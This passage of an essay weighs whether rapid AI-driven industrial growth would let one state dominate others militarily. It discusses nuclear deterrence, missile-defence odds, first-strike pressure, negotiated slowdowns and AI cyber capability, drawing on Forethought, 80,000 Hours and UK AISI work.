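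Doubling an economy by building more of the same factories would give a country more weapons without making them better. One suggestion in the Forethought podcast episode is that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That would follow if output doubled every 30 years and the larger economy were further along the same path. But the American economy is about six times the size of Germany's, which by this reasoning would put American technology more than 75 years ahead, and it is not that far ahead.

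### Nuclear weapons and rivals who act early

A rival with nuclear weapons can deter the leader without matching its factories. Britain has about 225 warheads and keeps at least one armed submarine at sea so it could retaliate even after a surprise attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that such deterrence limits what even a state with far superior technology can force others to do.

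The United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but still can't dictate to it, according to a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. In an economy that doubled every year, a lead of just under four years would produce a gap of that size. The 15-fold figure uses market exchange rates, and the gap is much smaller at purchasing-power parity. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that a large economic lead doesn't automatically overcome a nuclear arsenal.

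A much bigger economy might eventually be able to stop a rival's warheads by building missile defences. If the rival launched 200 warheads, a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each one would let two through on average and have only a 13% chance of stopping them all. Using eleven interceptors per warhead, each with an even chance of success, would raise that chance to about 90%. That would take 2,200 interceptors, which is not many for an economy that has doubled several times.

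The second calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. But a decoy that fools one would probably fool the others too, so extra interceptors could add much less protection. The rival could also build more warheads or deliver them in another way. Mass production makes missile defence more plausible, but it does not solve the problem of telling warheads from decoys.

AI might instead help a state find its opponent's weapons before they could be used. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, says some theorists think AI could locate and destroy an entire arsenal at once or disable the networks that control it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could combine data from many sensors to track submarines or mobile missiles, but they doubt it could do so reliably enough, because the ocean is vast and noisy and states would respond with countermeasures. A leader would have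 to be almost certain of success before attacking, since a few missed warheads could destroy the attacker's largest cities.

Rivals might act before such a defence worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a state which expects to lose its ability to retaliate may feel pressure to strike first. A leading power that expects to be overtaken could face similar pressure. The build-up to fast industrial growth would probably take several years and involve power plants, mines and factories that satellites can see, so rivals would have time and warning. They could use sanctions, sabotage or threats before resorting to war. Davidson leaves military intervention out of his analysis, which makes his route to dominance look easier than it would be.

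The same warning would give governments time to negotiate. Shulman thinks the great powers could slow growth significantly, for example from doubling every month to doubling every year, if they agreed on ways to limit their fear of one another. This would make a lead much less valuable. A six-month lead means 64 times the output if economies double monthly, but only 1.4 times if they double yearly. Each government would also have less reason to cheat, although all of them would need a way to check that the others were complying.

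### Strength that needs no new factories

Copying software takes far less time than building robots, so some military capabilities can grow before factories produce more. Breaking into computer networks and defending them are the clearest cases, because the work is all done on computers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has been tracking how well AI systems perform cyber tasks on their own. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that the newest systems did better on its tasks than the earlier trend had predicted. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology perhaps takes one to four years. A better program can also be used at once, whereas Binder's automated economy would first take several years to build.

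AISI's tests don't measure military strength directly. A simulated network is easier to study than a real one with alert defenders, who can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. A successful intrusion might shut down a power grid for a few days, but it can't hold territory. Running many copies of an AI system also takes chips and electricity, so industry still limits how much a state can do at once. And because software is easy to copy, a single theft could erase a lead in cyber capability.

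A state with better software could still weaken a much larger industrial power. MacAskill points out that a successful cyberattack on an automated army might let the attacker take control of it as well as disable it. A state with millions of military robots would therefore have to protect their software and the factories' update systems against rivals whose AI might become much better in the time it takes to build another factory.
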